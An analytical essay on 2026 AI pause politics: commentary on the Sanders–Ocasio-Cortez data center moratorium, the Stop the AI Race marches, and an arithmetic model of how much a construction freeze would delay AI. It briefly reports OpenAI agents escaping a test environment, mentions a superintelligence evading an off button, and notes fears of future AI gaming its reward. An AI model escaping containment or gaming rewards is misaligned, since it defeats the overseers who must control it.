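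Job loss was the only ordinary reason that Shapira shared with Sanders. He told his viewers that AI was already taking people's jobs, and a few weeks later he described a $500 bet he had made, at even odds, that American unemployment would reach 6.4% by April 2028. He had lost a similar bet about 2023 to 2025. Toward the end of the March broadcast, he wondered how the public would react once people felt that AI was replacing them. Nagel asked whether they hadn't just seen that reaction when two politicians called for a ban on data centers. Shapira agreed, but said that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez were "somewhat on the wings of the party" and that he didn't know whether their position would ever become centrist.

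A few minutes earlier, he had said he did not "necessarily feel like a huge news event happened" in the past month. He was explaining why a monthly show can skip some of the news, so I wouldn't give the remark much weight. Still, it would be a strange thing to say if he thought a senator had just introduced a real pause on AI.

### "Big props", and an off button

Shapira was much kinder about the moratorium in a later interview with David Sirota, *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*. Sirota is a journalist who wrote speeches for Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign and helped come up with the story of *Don't Look Up*, a film in which two astronomers fail to make anyone care about an approaching comet. Shapira told him that his own policy position was "similar" to Sanders's call for a moratorium. He summed up the reasons as a big problem for jobs and for existential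 risk, and said "big props to that". He then played a clip in which Sanders warns that humans may lose control of AI but doesn't mention data centers.

Sirota answered that, at the "absolute minimum", the build-out of data centers needed to pause. He listed its effects on the environment, energy and jobs, along with the existential ones, and invited Shapira to choose. Shapira chose the existential ones because he thought they were much bigger. Sirota's point, though, was that people don't have to agree on this, because those who don't believe in existential risk probably still mind when their electricity bill goes up.

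That is a better case for the coalition than Nagel's, and it's probably how a moratorium would pass if one ever did. But people who joined over electricity prices can leave once prices fall, and the members worried about extinction would then lose their majority without having won any rule about AI safety.

I doubt Shapira had changed his mind since March. He was talking to an old ally of Sanders, "similar" is a loose word, and about four minutes later he described a different policy as the ideal one. That policy, which he took from Yudkowsky, was an international treaty under which governments would at the very least build an off button, so that they could stop AI before it was too late if most of the world agreed it was getting out of hand. Under the treaty, nobody would be free to unleash the next AI on their own.

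Governments could build an off button for AI and leave it unused for years while development carried on as before. To build one, they would presumably have to know where the large collections of chips were and be able to shut them down, and the moratorium would give them very little of that knowledge or ability. The bill would stop the supply of new computers, which is the wrong thing to stop for Shapira's purpose because it leaves the running ones alone.

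Sirota liked the idea, which reminded him of the telephone line between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He also raised the objection that a superintelligence might get around any off button, but said he did not think AI could do that yet. That may be right, but the button would work only if the governments pressed it before the AI was dangerous enough to resist, when they would have the least evidence and the most to lose.

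Earlier in the interview, Shapira had argued that this was harder than climate change. He said solar power can replace coal without people giving up very much, but nothing can replace AI, so everybody, including armies, will want to build it. If he is right, other countries would still have strong reasons to continue after one country froze development. This is a stronger argument for a treaty than the one he had given on March 25.

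### Sanders aboard the Doom Train

In the description of his *Live Q&A*, recorded on April 24 and released on April 28, Shapira welcomes Sanders "aboard the Doom Train". He was reacting to a post Sanders had written on X a couple of hours before the recording, rather than to the bill. In the post, Sanders called uncontrolled AI "a severe danger to all of humanity" and announced the Senate panel of April 29, a discussion with American and Chinese scientists about international cooperation. Shapira's segment on the post does not mention the data center moratorium, although Sanders was by then the best-known backer of one.

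Shapira was delighted that a US senator was "talking in the language that we've been saying for over a decade". He read out the title on the poster, which called AI an existential threat, and was pleased that it was not about "unemployment doom". He said that he was not the biggest fan of Sanders, but that Sanders was "acting incredibly sane" on the single most important issue, and that he might even vote for him. He did not care whether Sanders got all the details right and said, "It's just a massive win."

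The post also addressed Shapira's main complaint from March, that the bill was a plan for one country when he wanted a treaty. Sanders was now proposing to talk to China. A panel discussion isn't binding, but it pointed toward the policy Shapira wanted more clearly than the bill did.

It is less clear whether Sanders accepts the arguments for AI doom. In the material Shapira read out, he doesn't make the case for the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence. He cites worried scientists such as Hinton and asks why nobody is listening to them. This is a sensible way for a politician to reach a view about a technical subject, but if enough prominent scientists told him that the danger had passed, he would have no argument of his own for staying worried.

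### What a pause would cost

About ten minutes before the Sanders segment, a viewer asked whether a pause on training might push the labs toward more constrained research, and so toward a more docile AI. Shapira didn't want to rely on that. He would ban frontier research as well as training, and even monitor existing data centers, although this felt "icky as hell" to him. These measures go well beyond both the bill and the treaty he had described in March.

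He worried about research because a human brain runs on only about 20 watts, so he thought a mind much smarter than Einstein could run on his laptop if somebody found the right program. Even an old iPad, he thought, could probably run something smarter than himself. If so, a freeze on data centers could only delay the arrival of such a mind. He still favored a pause because more time might open up new ways for things to go well, but he was "just not that optimistic about the outcome".

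I don't think the brain comparison fully supports his conclusion. It shows that human-level thinking doesn't need a power station, but it doesn't show that a laptop chip could do the same work. Even if the right program exists, finding it may require enormous experiments in data centers, in which case a shortage of data centers would delay the discovery too.

Another viewer, EJJ, kept sending donations with the objection that people who fear AI will end up lobbying for a surveillance state, which bad actors will use. Shapira answered with Yudkowsky's point that controls on nuclear weapons have not made most people's lives much worse. The comparison works fairly well for data centers but badly for laptops. If Shapira was right about what a laptop could do, monitoring would eventually have to reach into people's homes. EJJ would then have a point, and Shapira would find it harder to promise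 that a pause will be unobtrusive.

On the other costs he was frank. A centralized off button would slow down the economy and make it harder to cure cancer, and he called this "a giant cost". If he got cancer himself, he said, he would wish that AI had progressed faster. He still thought it was worth paying, because extinction has no undo button. (He also pointed out that he was arguing against his own Google stock options.)

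### "Bernie Sanders gets it"

A week later, Shapira and Nagel went through recent posts on X in Shapira's broadcast *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026). One segment is titled "Bernie Sanders Gets It". Shapira read out a post in which Sanders said he could understand why the owners of the AI industry wanted more wealth and didn't worry about job losses or privacy, but he could not understand how anyone could ignore leading scientists who warned that AI might escape human control, "with possibly catastrophic results".

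Sanders's post mentions jobs and billionaires first, but unlike the bill's findings, it uses them only as a contrast with what he finds truly baffling. "Yes, thank you, Bernie," said Shapira, who called the post "a major dose of sanity". He also called it "really the big news", which was stronger praise than he had given the moratorium the day it was announced.

Again the post contained no policy, and Shapira did not mention the bill. He said Sanders had "untenable socialist ideas", which he was happy to set aside, and that Sanders's ideas about AI were the best around. But he worried about Sanders as the messenger, saying that many people see him as a wingnut and that the country was not going to unify behind him. This is a serious problem for someone who wants an international treaty, because a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate.

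### What Shapira would ban

By June, Shapira had a government action he liked better. The Trump administration had used export controls to ban Claude Fable, a new model from Anthropic. His position in another livestream on June 16, *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, was roughly "I see AI getting paused. I feel good." He thought the government had acted like a clown show, from bad motives and with no thought of China or a treaty. But he also thought the ban had proved that a government could stop an AI model, so nobody could call that unthinkable any more.

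Shapira will cheer for a pause even if it is badly designed or poorly justified. That makes his coolness in March toward the moratorium more telling. The Fable ban was muddled, but it stopped a frontier model, which the moratorium would not do.

Nathan Labenz, one of the hosts, asked Shapira what he wanted to ban. "Vaguely I would say frontier AI capabilities," he answered. He wanted no more upgrades for a while, but people could keep the models they had. He would not give up Fable or its predecessors even if he could turn back the clock. Part of the reason is that current models have behaved better than he feared. In March he had conceded to a caller that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gets a lot done without trying to take over anything. He fears the next kind of AI, which will learn more by trial and error and do whatever it takes to get a higher score.

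The other host, Prakash Narayanan, objected that companies were about to spend a trillion dollars or more on AI infrastructure over two years, and that a pause would cause a depression by leaving them unable to earn it back. Shapira disagreed. He said there was a "glide path" because existing data centers could still make trillions by running today's AI for uses people had already found. This is a decent defense of a training stop but a worse one of the moratorium, which would also leave companies with half-finished buildings that could not run anything.

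By June, Shapira wanted close to the reverse of what Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had proposed. Their moratorium would stop new data centers but let the labs train whatever they liked, whereas he wanted to stop the next model and let the computers run. He never fully reconciled this with the treaty against building data centers that he had suggested in March, and he told Labenz that policy was "really not even my wheelhouse".

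Shapira's "big props" to the moratorium therefore look to me like approval of its direction. He welcomed, more warmly each time, a senator who said in public that AI might kill everyone. He was polite about the bill for Sanders's sake, but on March 25, when he had to judge it as a plan, he asked for a different one.

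## The Stop the AI Race march and the organizations that want a pause

On March 21, 2026, four days before Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, about 200 people marched through San Francisco in a protest called Stop the AI Race. They wanted the heads of the big AI companies to promise a pause, a demand unrelated to data centers. Understanding AI, which had a reporter there, called the march the largest AI safety protest in US history. Earlier protests had drawn closer to 25 people.

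### From Anthropic to Dolores Park

Stop The AI Race (2026) planned for protesters to meet at noon outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street for speeches, walk south to OpenAI in Mission Bay and then west to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and finish with a celebration in Dolores Park at four. Its event page lists 189 people as having attended, and Futurism reported nearly 200. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, mentioned only dozens outside Anthropic.

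Even a crowd of 200 is small compared with the crowds a single data center can draw. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, to oppose a project reportedly meant for Meta. The meeting ran past two in the morning.

Most of the marchers whom the Understanding AI reporter talked to were worried about AI taking over the world and killing people, as were the best-known speakers. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who helped organize the march, said outside Anthropic that he had watched humanity sleepwalk toward suicide for fifteen years. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said it was "not okay to pretend like this is normal". Will Fithian, a Berkeley professor, had come from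 his son's sixth birthday party and teared up as he wondered whether the boy would survive. Several other speakers talked about a different problem, chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. Members of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most powerful AI, and QuitGPT, a boycott campaign against ChatGPT, also joined the march.

The organizers still made only one demand, that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk each commit publicly to pausing frontier AI development if every other major lab did the same. Futurism left out the condition and reported that the protesters wanted "a complete stop to AI development", which would be a far bigger request. If Amodei had agreed to the actual demand, Anthropic could have kept training its models because the other labs had not stopped.

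### Why Trazzi asked for a conditional promise

Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer, fears that AI capable of automating AI research and improving itself could lead to human extinction. He nonetheless asked for a promise that may never take effect. He told Understanding AI that he had looked for a specific request that the companies' leaders and employees could support, rather than trying to hold the largest anti-AI protest possible.

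Trazzi had already tried this in September 2025, when he and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind's office on hunger strike for two and a half weeks. They demanded that Google commit to stop releasing models if everyone else agreed to stop. They gave up for health reasons before Google had agreed to anything, but the strike got a lot of press. Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a journalist asked Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other companies took part, and he said, "I think so."

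Trazzi counts the strike as a success. It's hard to know whether it influenced Hassabis's answer, since he was replying to a journalist and might have said the same without the strike. His three-word answer at a conference also fell short of the public commitment the strikers wanted. But the strike does show why the condition helps. A chief executive can agree to it without giving up anything to a competitor, so activists can easily ask for it and executives would find it awkward to refuse.

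Trazzi said support from Google employees had been crucial to the hunger strike, and he wanted the same from Anthropic employees who had joined because they believed the company would "scale responsibly". The organizers complain on their page that in February Anthropic "quietly dropped" a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. That commitment depended only on what Anthropic's models could do, whereas the one the marchers wanted would depend on every rival in the world. So they were asking Anthropic for less than it had once promised. But if the company had dropped the old promise for fear of falling behind, that excuse wouldn't apply to the new one.

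Stop The AI Race presented the companies as already partway to agreeing to a pause. Besides Hassabis's answer, the page cites Amodei, who said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race, and OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most work). Neither is much of a step toward a pause. Amodei's condition isn't met, because many more than two companies are in the race. OpenAI's commitment would still leave the leading lab free to finish building AGI, which Trazzi believes would kill everyone.

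### What a set of conditional promises would do

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the only developers, and all three made the promise and meant it. They would keep their word if they all stopped training, but also if they all carried on, because the condition for stopping would never have been met. To get them all to stop, somebody would have to set a date, define frontier development, and convince each lab that the other two had really stopped.

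Trazzi skipped over this when he told Campbell that he thought a pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to the conditional one. Such an agreement wouldn't by itself provide anyone to check compliance. Understanding AI notes that he deliberately left out the details of a pause because they are complicated and people would disagree about them, and that this helped build a larger coalition. That was probably a good tactic for an afternoon protest in March, but the details include nearly everything that makes a pause hard.

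The promises would still change something. Axios described the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. In a true prisoner's dilemma, verification alone doesn't help, because a lab that knew for certain that its rivals had stopped would take the chance to get ahead. A chief executive who sincerely makes Trazzi's promise is denying that his company is like that. He is saying that it would stop if the others did. Then all that is missing is trust, and inspections can supply some of that. (Whether a chief executive who said this would be telling the truth is another matter, and the only real test would be to stop everybody else.)

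### "We have Bernie on our side"

Several times during the march, Trazzi and others said with some excitement that "we have Bernie on our side", according to Understanding AI. By then, Sanders had been talking about loss of control for months and had announced that a bill was coming.

The march could not have endorsed the bill, because the sponsors had not yet published it. The surviving U.S. Senate draft is time-stamped three days after the march. The marchers could have known that Sanders wanted to halt data center construction, which he had been saying since December, but not what the bill would freeze, what it would do about exports, or how the freeze would end. They were claiming Sanders as an ally, much as Shapira did on his podcast.

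The march organizers' page and the bill's findings both cite Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and Musk, though not always for the same remarks. The organizers quote Amodei at Davos, while the sponsors cite his later remark about slowing down, which Sanders's office dates to February. For Altman, the organizers use the OpenAI charter and the sponsors use a passage from 2023. Both cite Hassabis's January remarks, but the sponsors restate his "I think so" as a plain statement of conditional support.

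Trazzi wanted Hassabis to turn his concession into a formal promise that kept his condition, while Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez used the same concession to argue for a law that has no such condition.

| | The marchers' conditional pause | The bill's construction freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The chief executive of every major lab, by making a public promise and then keeping it | Congress, by passing a law that binds everyone who builds AI data centers in the United States |
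| What stops | Development of new frontier models | Building and upgrading of AI data centers |
| Whether rivals must stop too | Yes, every other major lab in the world | No, but countries without comparable laws lose access to American AI hardware |
| How anyone checks | The organizers don't specify a method or an inspector | The Energy Department can issue subpoenas and inspect sites |
| What ends it | The organizers set no end, but presumably a lab could resume once any other did | Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and data centers, and expressly lifts the freeze |

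The conditional pause has the right target if the danger is the next model, but Musk, a Chinese lab, or a new company that nobody had thought to ask could prevent it by refusing to take part. Once the data center freeze became law, it wouldn't depend on any company's consent. But it would only stop new data centers, so the labs could still train the models the marchers feared.

The pause on AI development that the marchers want is a better target than a moratorium on data center construction, but it is harder to verify. An inspector can see cranes and new cooling pipes from the road, but not what the chips inside are computing or what researchers are trying out on a small scale.

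Someone who wanted a conditional pause might still welcome the freeze. A lab that pauses has most to fear from a rival that keeps training in secret and comes out far ahead. If nobody in the United States could add data centers, an American lab that cheated would have only the chips it already had and would gain less by cheating, which makes a promise to pause a little safer to keep. The freeze does nothing about labs abroad that cheat using their own supply of hardware, which are the ones American executives usually bring up.

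Neither measure was close to happening. One forecaster with a strong record told Understanding AI that the bill's chance of passing was "less than zero". The marchers did not get a commitment from any of the three companies.

### What pause advocates said about the bill

Soares's speech and the PauseAI members in the crowd show that people from both organizations wanted a pause on frontier AI, but not what either organization thought of a bill that came out four days later. On March 25, Shapira passed on to his viewers Yudkowsky's remark that the sponsors were behaving like sane, normal people. The remark praises the two politicians, but someone could agree with it and still think a construction freeze was the wrong policy.

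The Future of Life Institute had more of a stake in the bill than anyone else, since the findings quote both its 2023 letter and its superintelligence statement. Its April 1 newsletter, *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, which goes to more than 70,000 subscribers, put the moratorium second among the month's three main items. The item summarizes the bill neutrally, without endorsing it. It says that the freeze would last until Congress had put safeguards in place for "workers, consumers, and the environment", and it gives existential risk, environmental damage and electricity costs as the reasons for urgency. It leaves out the condition that the federal government approve AI products before release, which is curious because that condition is the closest the bill comes to what the institute had asked for in 2025.

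The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, covered the bill in its newsletter. *AISN #71* describes the conditions for lifting the freeze, starting with federal review of AI products, and takes no position on whether they are good ones. Its main observation is that no country currently meets the bill's requirements, so the bill would for now ban all exports of American AI chips. The newsletter also notes that regulators would have to decide what counts as a "comparable" law abroad.

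Shakeel Hashim criticized the bill in *AI populism's safety problem*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer the week after the announcement. He called it "not a well-thought-out piece of legislation" and objected that the sponsors never define "safe" or "effective", although the freeze can't end until AI products are both. He thought the worst effect of an American moratorium would be to move AI development to countries with even fewer guardrails. He called the export ban "at best a stopgap" against that and said the sponsors didn't explain how to reach an international treaty.

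Hashim's last complaint is close to Shapira's, but it is stronger because Hashim had read further into the bill and took the export ban into account. A defender of the bill could answer that a law can't contain a treaty, and that other governments would at least have a reason to talk if they wanted American chips. Still, the sponsors didn't tell the president to open negotiations, which they could have done.

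Hashim admitted that it was hard to care much about the details of a bill with almost no chance of becoming law. He cared more about who was in the coalition behind it. He considered safety advocates "a very junior partner" and expected the environmental and labor groups to get their way when the coalition had to choose. He pointed out that Sanders had talked about extinction at length when announcing the bill and Ocasio-Cortez had not. He asked whether the subject would still come up once she succeeded Sanders as leader of the left. He had some reason to ask, since her office's June announcement of the House version no longer mentioned the future of humanity.

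Still, Hashim didn't want safety advocates to walk away. He thought that careful, technical regulation with real force was even less likely in the current Congress, and that populism might be the only way for existential risk to get a hearing. Brad Carson, who leads a political fund that backs candidates in favor of AI safeguards, seems to have been in a similar position, with Sanders as his second choice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him as saying that "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

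### From the chief executives to City Hall

Stop the AI Race marched again on July 11, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. The writer Robin Sloan, who was there, put the crowd in the "low hundreds." In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but came because this one had an objective that could conceivably be met. He isn't sure the danger is as existential as the "doomiest doomers" think, and he doesn't want to outlaw language models. Even if development stopped at once, he argues, businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb the models that already exist. That is a good reason to stop training new models and keep existing data centers running, but not to freeze the construction of new ones.

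The aims had shifted since March, when Trazzi had wanted a request tailored to people inside the companies. For July he brought in thirteen groups, and the blogger Scott Alexander expected about half of the marchers to come from the AI safety community and half from the kind of groups that oppose data centers. The July demand also added China as a condition. Each company was to stop developing more powerful models if China and every other major AI company did the same. This makes the promise safer to give, because an executive can no longer object that China would carry on, but China's agreement would also be the hardest to get.

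By then Anthropic had come close to agreeing to the marchers' demand. Sloan quotes a post from the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on the effects of AI on society, about building systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had stopped. If such systems existed, the institute wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Sloan thought this matched the spirit of the demand, with a few extra clauses. Trazzi was less satisfied, and objected that Anthropic had said what it expected to do without committing to do it.

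Trazzi had a point about the verb. But the institute had also noticed that the March demand didn't say how anyone would know that the others had stopped. Without a way to check, an honest company probably can't promise much more than this. Trazzi's best reply would be that a firm commitment, unlike an expectation, gives a company a reason to get a verification system built.

The lab employees' appeal to the US government, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures on July 28 and called for an international effort to develop those tools. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* names Amodei, two of his Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Trazzi had hoped to reach these same people in March, though there is no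 evidence that his marches influenced them. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, with a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune (2026) reported. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Amodei's signature didn't oblige Anthropic to pause even if all its rivals did.

The statement also moved responsibility to Washington, with the chief executives asking the government to act after the marchers had asked them to. But on September 4, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs themselves to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that this kind of coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Unlike the marchers, they also proposed an end point, asking the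 labs to keep working together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems. That point would be hard to identify, but it is a condition about AI, unlike most of the conditions in the Sanders bill.

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, responded more bluntly to the labs' appeals for help, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Support for audits is a fair test of the labs' sincerity because an audit is much less of a burden than a pause, and a company that wanted somebody to verify a slowdown would need to let auditors in anyway. OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards that no government yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

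With no response from Washington, Stop the AI Race turned to San Francisco's government. It called a march from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier model development in the city. The campaign thus dropped its defining condition, since a city order would have required labs in San Francisco to stop whether or not Google or anyone in China did.

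That is much closer in form to the Sanders bill than to the promise of March 21, and it has the weakness Shapira saw in any pause limited to one place. It may be even weaker than the bill, because researchers with laptops can move to Oakland, while a data center under construction in Texas can't move, and the chips that train their models are mostly elsewhere already. The city's main advantages were that its officials might listen and that a declaration from the home of OpenAI and Anthropic would have been widely reported.

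### OpenAI's own pause

OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals or a government. Altman said the company had to pause training after its agents escaped a test environment, an incident OpenAI revealed in July.

During that pause, OpenAI did something like what the marchers had asked for, without the condition they had attached. It's a modest precedent, because the company stopped over a particular failure and could presumably expect to resume training before a competitor had gained much. A pause meant to last until somebody knows how to control superintelligence would be a much greater sacrifice, and the labs say they would need each other to join that kind of pause. OpenAI had also imposed the pause on itself, so it could end it whenever it liked.

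## The LessWrong objection: how much would a construction freeze slow AI?

Someone who mainly wants labs to stop training more dangerous models could still support a construction freeze if it bought enough time. In March 2026, a writer on LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI catastrophe for well over a decade, shared Sanders's worry that humans could lose control of AI. But the writer considered a data center moratorium a risky strategy for AI safety because it would barely slow AI and might make better laws harder to pass.

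The author was responding to Sanders's video announcing that a bill was coming, before its text was available. Parts of the argument look different now that the text exists.

### The argument before the bill

The author thought that if Congress ever passed a moratorium, it would soon repeal it, because the economy relies on expected growth from AI, the government worries about keeping up with China's military, and the labs and their investors have far more political leverage than Sanders.

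Existing data centers would keep running during the freeze, and companies would invest in better research on the chips they already had, or in energy infrastructure for when construction could resume. So the author thought that even a year-long freeze "might only delay frontier AI capabilities by a matter of months."

The author also asked what Sanders meant to do with the extra time, arguing that a few months wouldn't solve job losses and an American freeze wouldn't slow China. They wanted a treaty banning superintelligence instead. Governments would enforce it by monitoring the compute in data centers, roughly as they monitor nuclear material.

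But the author's main worry was political. They thought most people hear "data center moratorium" as a complaint about water and electricity, whatever Sanders intends by it. If AI safety became associated with that complaint, opponents could dismiss it as left-wing environmentalism, and advocates of every later compute governance proposal would have to overcome the same association.

These two halves depend on each other. Delaying AI by several years might justify a nasty partisan fight, but a delay of a few weeks wouldn't justify even mild ridicule. So it matters how long "a matter of months" is.

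### What the text changes

The bill has no end date. The LessWrong author assumed a one-year freeze and called even that "wildly unlikely" under the current administration. The bill would allow a much longer freeze, but a later Congress could still end it with one sentence, so the lack of an end date doesn't make the forecast of an early repeal more or less plausible.

The ban on upgrades matters more. The author pictured labs doing better research with the compute they had, which the bill allows. But if "upgrading" includes replacing old chips with new ones, the labs couldn't improve the compute itself.

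The text also addresses the question about the extra time, at least formally, because it makes the policies the author wanted Sanders to work on a condition of ending the freeze, though Congress may not pass them. The export ban is at least an attempt to deal with development abroad, which the author assumed Sanders had ignored.

The rest of the argument stands, since the bill would leave finished data centers running.

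### A simple model of the delay

Suppose the quality of the best models depends on "effective compute", meaning the physical compute that goes into them multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In a normal year, physical compute grows by a factor of *h* and algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by a factor of *a*, so effective compute grows by a factor of *h* × *a*.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so that every doubling counts as an equal step. A normal year brings ln *h* + ln *a* of progress. During a freeze the ln *h* part stops and the ln *a* part carries on. If the freeze lasts *T* months, the labs come out of it missing *T* months' worth of hardware growth, and the delay is the time they would normally have needed to cover that distance:

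delay = *T* × ln *h* / (ln *h* + ln *a*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose compute triples every year and better methods also give a threefold gain. Hardware accounts for half of all progress, so a twelve-month freeze delays progress by six months. If better methods gave a ninefold gain instead, hardware would account for a third, and the same freeze would cause a four-month delay.

In this model, the delay is always shorter than the freeze as long as methods improve at all. The claim that a year's freeze would delay AI by "a matter of months" is therefore true on nearly any assumptions, almost by arithmetic alone. It fits a delay of two months as well as one of ten, but a policy that delays AI by two months is very different from one that delays it by ten.

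### Current rates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, publishes several growth rates for compute, which differ because they cover different things. Its *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, while spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

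For a construction freeze, 2.6 is probably the more relevant figure because it measures growth in the stock of chips, which the freeze would stop. Training compute has risen faster partly because labs run more chips together and train for longer, and they could still do some of that in existing buildings. But frontier labs are also expanding faster than the world as a whole, so 5 is a reasonable upper figure.

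The estimates of algorithmic progress are much further apart:

- **About 1.3-fold a year.** *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is a skeptical essay whose author counts only improvements to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Better training data and reasoning methods come on top of this.
- **About 3.5-fold.** This is the estimate of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and it is close to several others.
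- **About 6.3-fold.** This is a forecaster's overall best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, and it includes improvements made after the main training run.
- **About 60-fold.** MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

The table shows what a one-year freeze would cost at each of these rates.

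| Yearly gain from better methods | Delay if compute grows 2.6-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 9.4 months | 10.3 months |
| 3.5-fold | 5.2 months | 6.7 months |
| 6.3-fold | 4.1 months | 5.6 months |
| 60-fold | 2.3 months | 3.4 months |

The top row is too narrow for this purpose, since labs would keep improving their data during a freeze. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 1.9 times as efficient each year, and a year's freeze would delay AI progress by seven to nine months. But these models were tiny by today's standards, and the frontier labs have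 methods and data they don't publish.

The bottom row, by contrast, overstates progress at the frontier, because a developer that is catching up can copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, which frontier developers cannot do. Even as a measure of catching up, 60 may be high. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used slopes that imply a 16- to 26-fold gain, and found them reasonable or slightly high.

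That leaves a delay of roughly four to seven months for each year of freeze. A three-year freeze would cause a delay of 16 to 20 months at the 3.5-fold rate. So the LessWrong author was right about a one-year freeze, and how much the bill would slow AI depends on how long Congress would leave it in place.

The sponsors didn't define "upgrading", so the delay would depend partly on whether a court let companies swap in newer chips. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar of AI chips buys grows about 1.5-fold each year. If companies' compute grew at about that rate while building was frozen, then by the same arithmetic the delay at the 3.5-fold rate would drop from 5.2 months to 3.0, or from 6.7 to 5.1, a reduction of about two months for every year of the freeze.

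### Why falling prices are the wrong number

The estimated delay would be much smaller if we based it on the price of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In their best example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. If we used 13 for *a*, a year's freeze would delay AI by only about three to five months.

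But this is the price of running a finished model, and the formula needs the cost of training a new one. The two can diverge widely, because a lab can train a very large model, use its outputs to teach a small one (a process called distillation), and sell the small one's answers for very little. The skeptical essay attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. Distillation lowers the price of performance that labs have already reached, but somebody still has to train the large model.

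Some of the fall also comes from better chips, which the formula already counts under *h*. And some of it is just business. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and at 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until its competitors catch up. A lab that halves its profit margin has made AI cheaper without learning anything about how to build it. (A reader also asked about subsidies, since companies that lose money on each customer are selling below cost.)

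In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove these effects by looking only at open models, which leave less room for a premium because anyone can host them, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about threefold a year. This is close to the estimates for training but does not confirm them, because it still measures running costs.

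Prices matter to a freeze in one way, because a lab that can serve the same customers with fewer chips can use the rest for research.

### Moving chips from customers to research

The formula assumes that labs would divide their chips among different uses during a freeze in the same proportions as before, which they surely wouldn't. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a useful model in which a developer divides its compute among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capabilities research, so four times the compute gives twice the pace.

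A lab that spends a quarter of its compute on capabilities research would progress about 41% faster if it raised that share to half. If it used all its compute for research, it would progress twice as fast but have no customers. Compute in this model normally quadruples each year, which would also double the pace. So a lab that gave up its entire business could make up for only one year of missing chips.

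No lab would go that far, because customers pay for the chips. But a partial shift is quite likely, especially if a lab believed its rivals were making one. This would shorten the delay, and, unfortunately for AI safety advocates, the lab could take the chips from safety research as easily as from serving customers.

### Experiments need chips too

The other big omission has the opposite effect. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use compute, but the formula assumes that methods would keep improving at the same rate whatever happened to the supply of chips.

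Whitfill and colleagues put this into an equation for the rate at which methods improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of the methods and *E* is the compute labs use for experiments. Because β is positive, each percentage gain is harder to find than the last, so labs need more and more compute for experiments to keep improving the methods at a steady rate.

From this they derive that progress in AI agents is proportional to growth in compute. They measure progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working hours, that an agent can finish in half of its attempts. If compute growth halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending forecasts have compute growing more slowly from about 2028. Using those forecasts, they project that agents able to do a month's work would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

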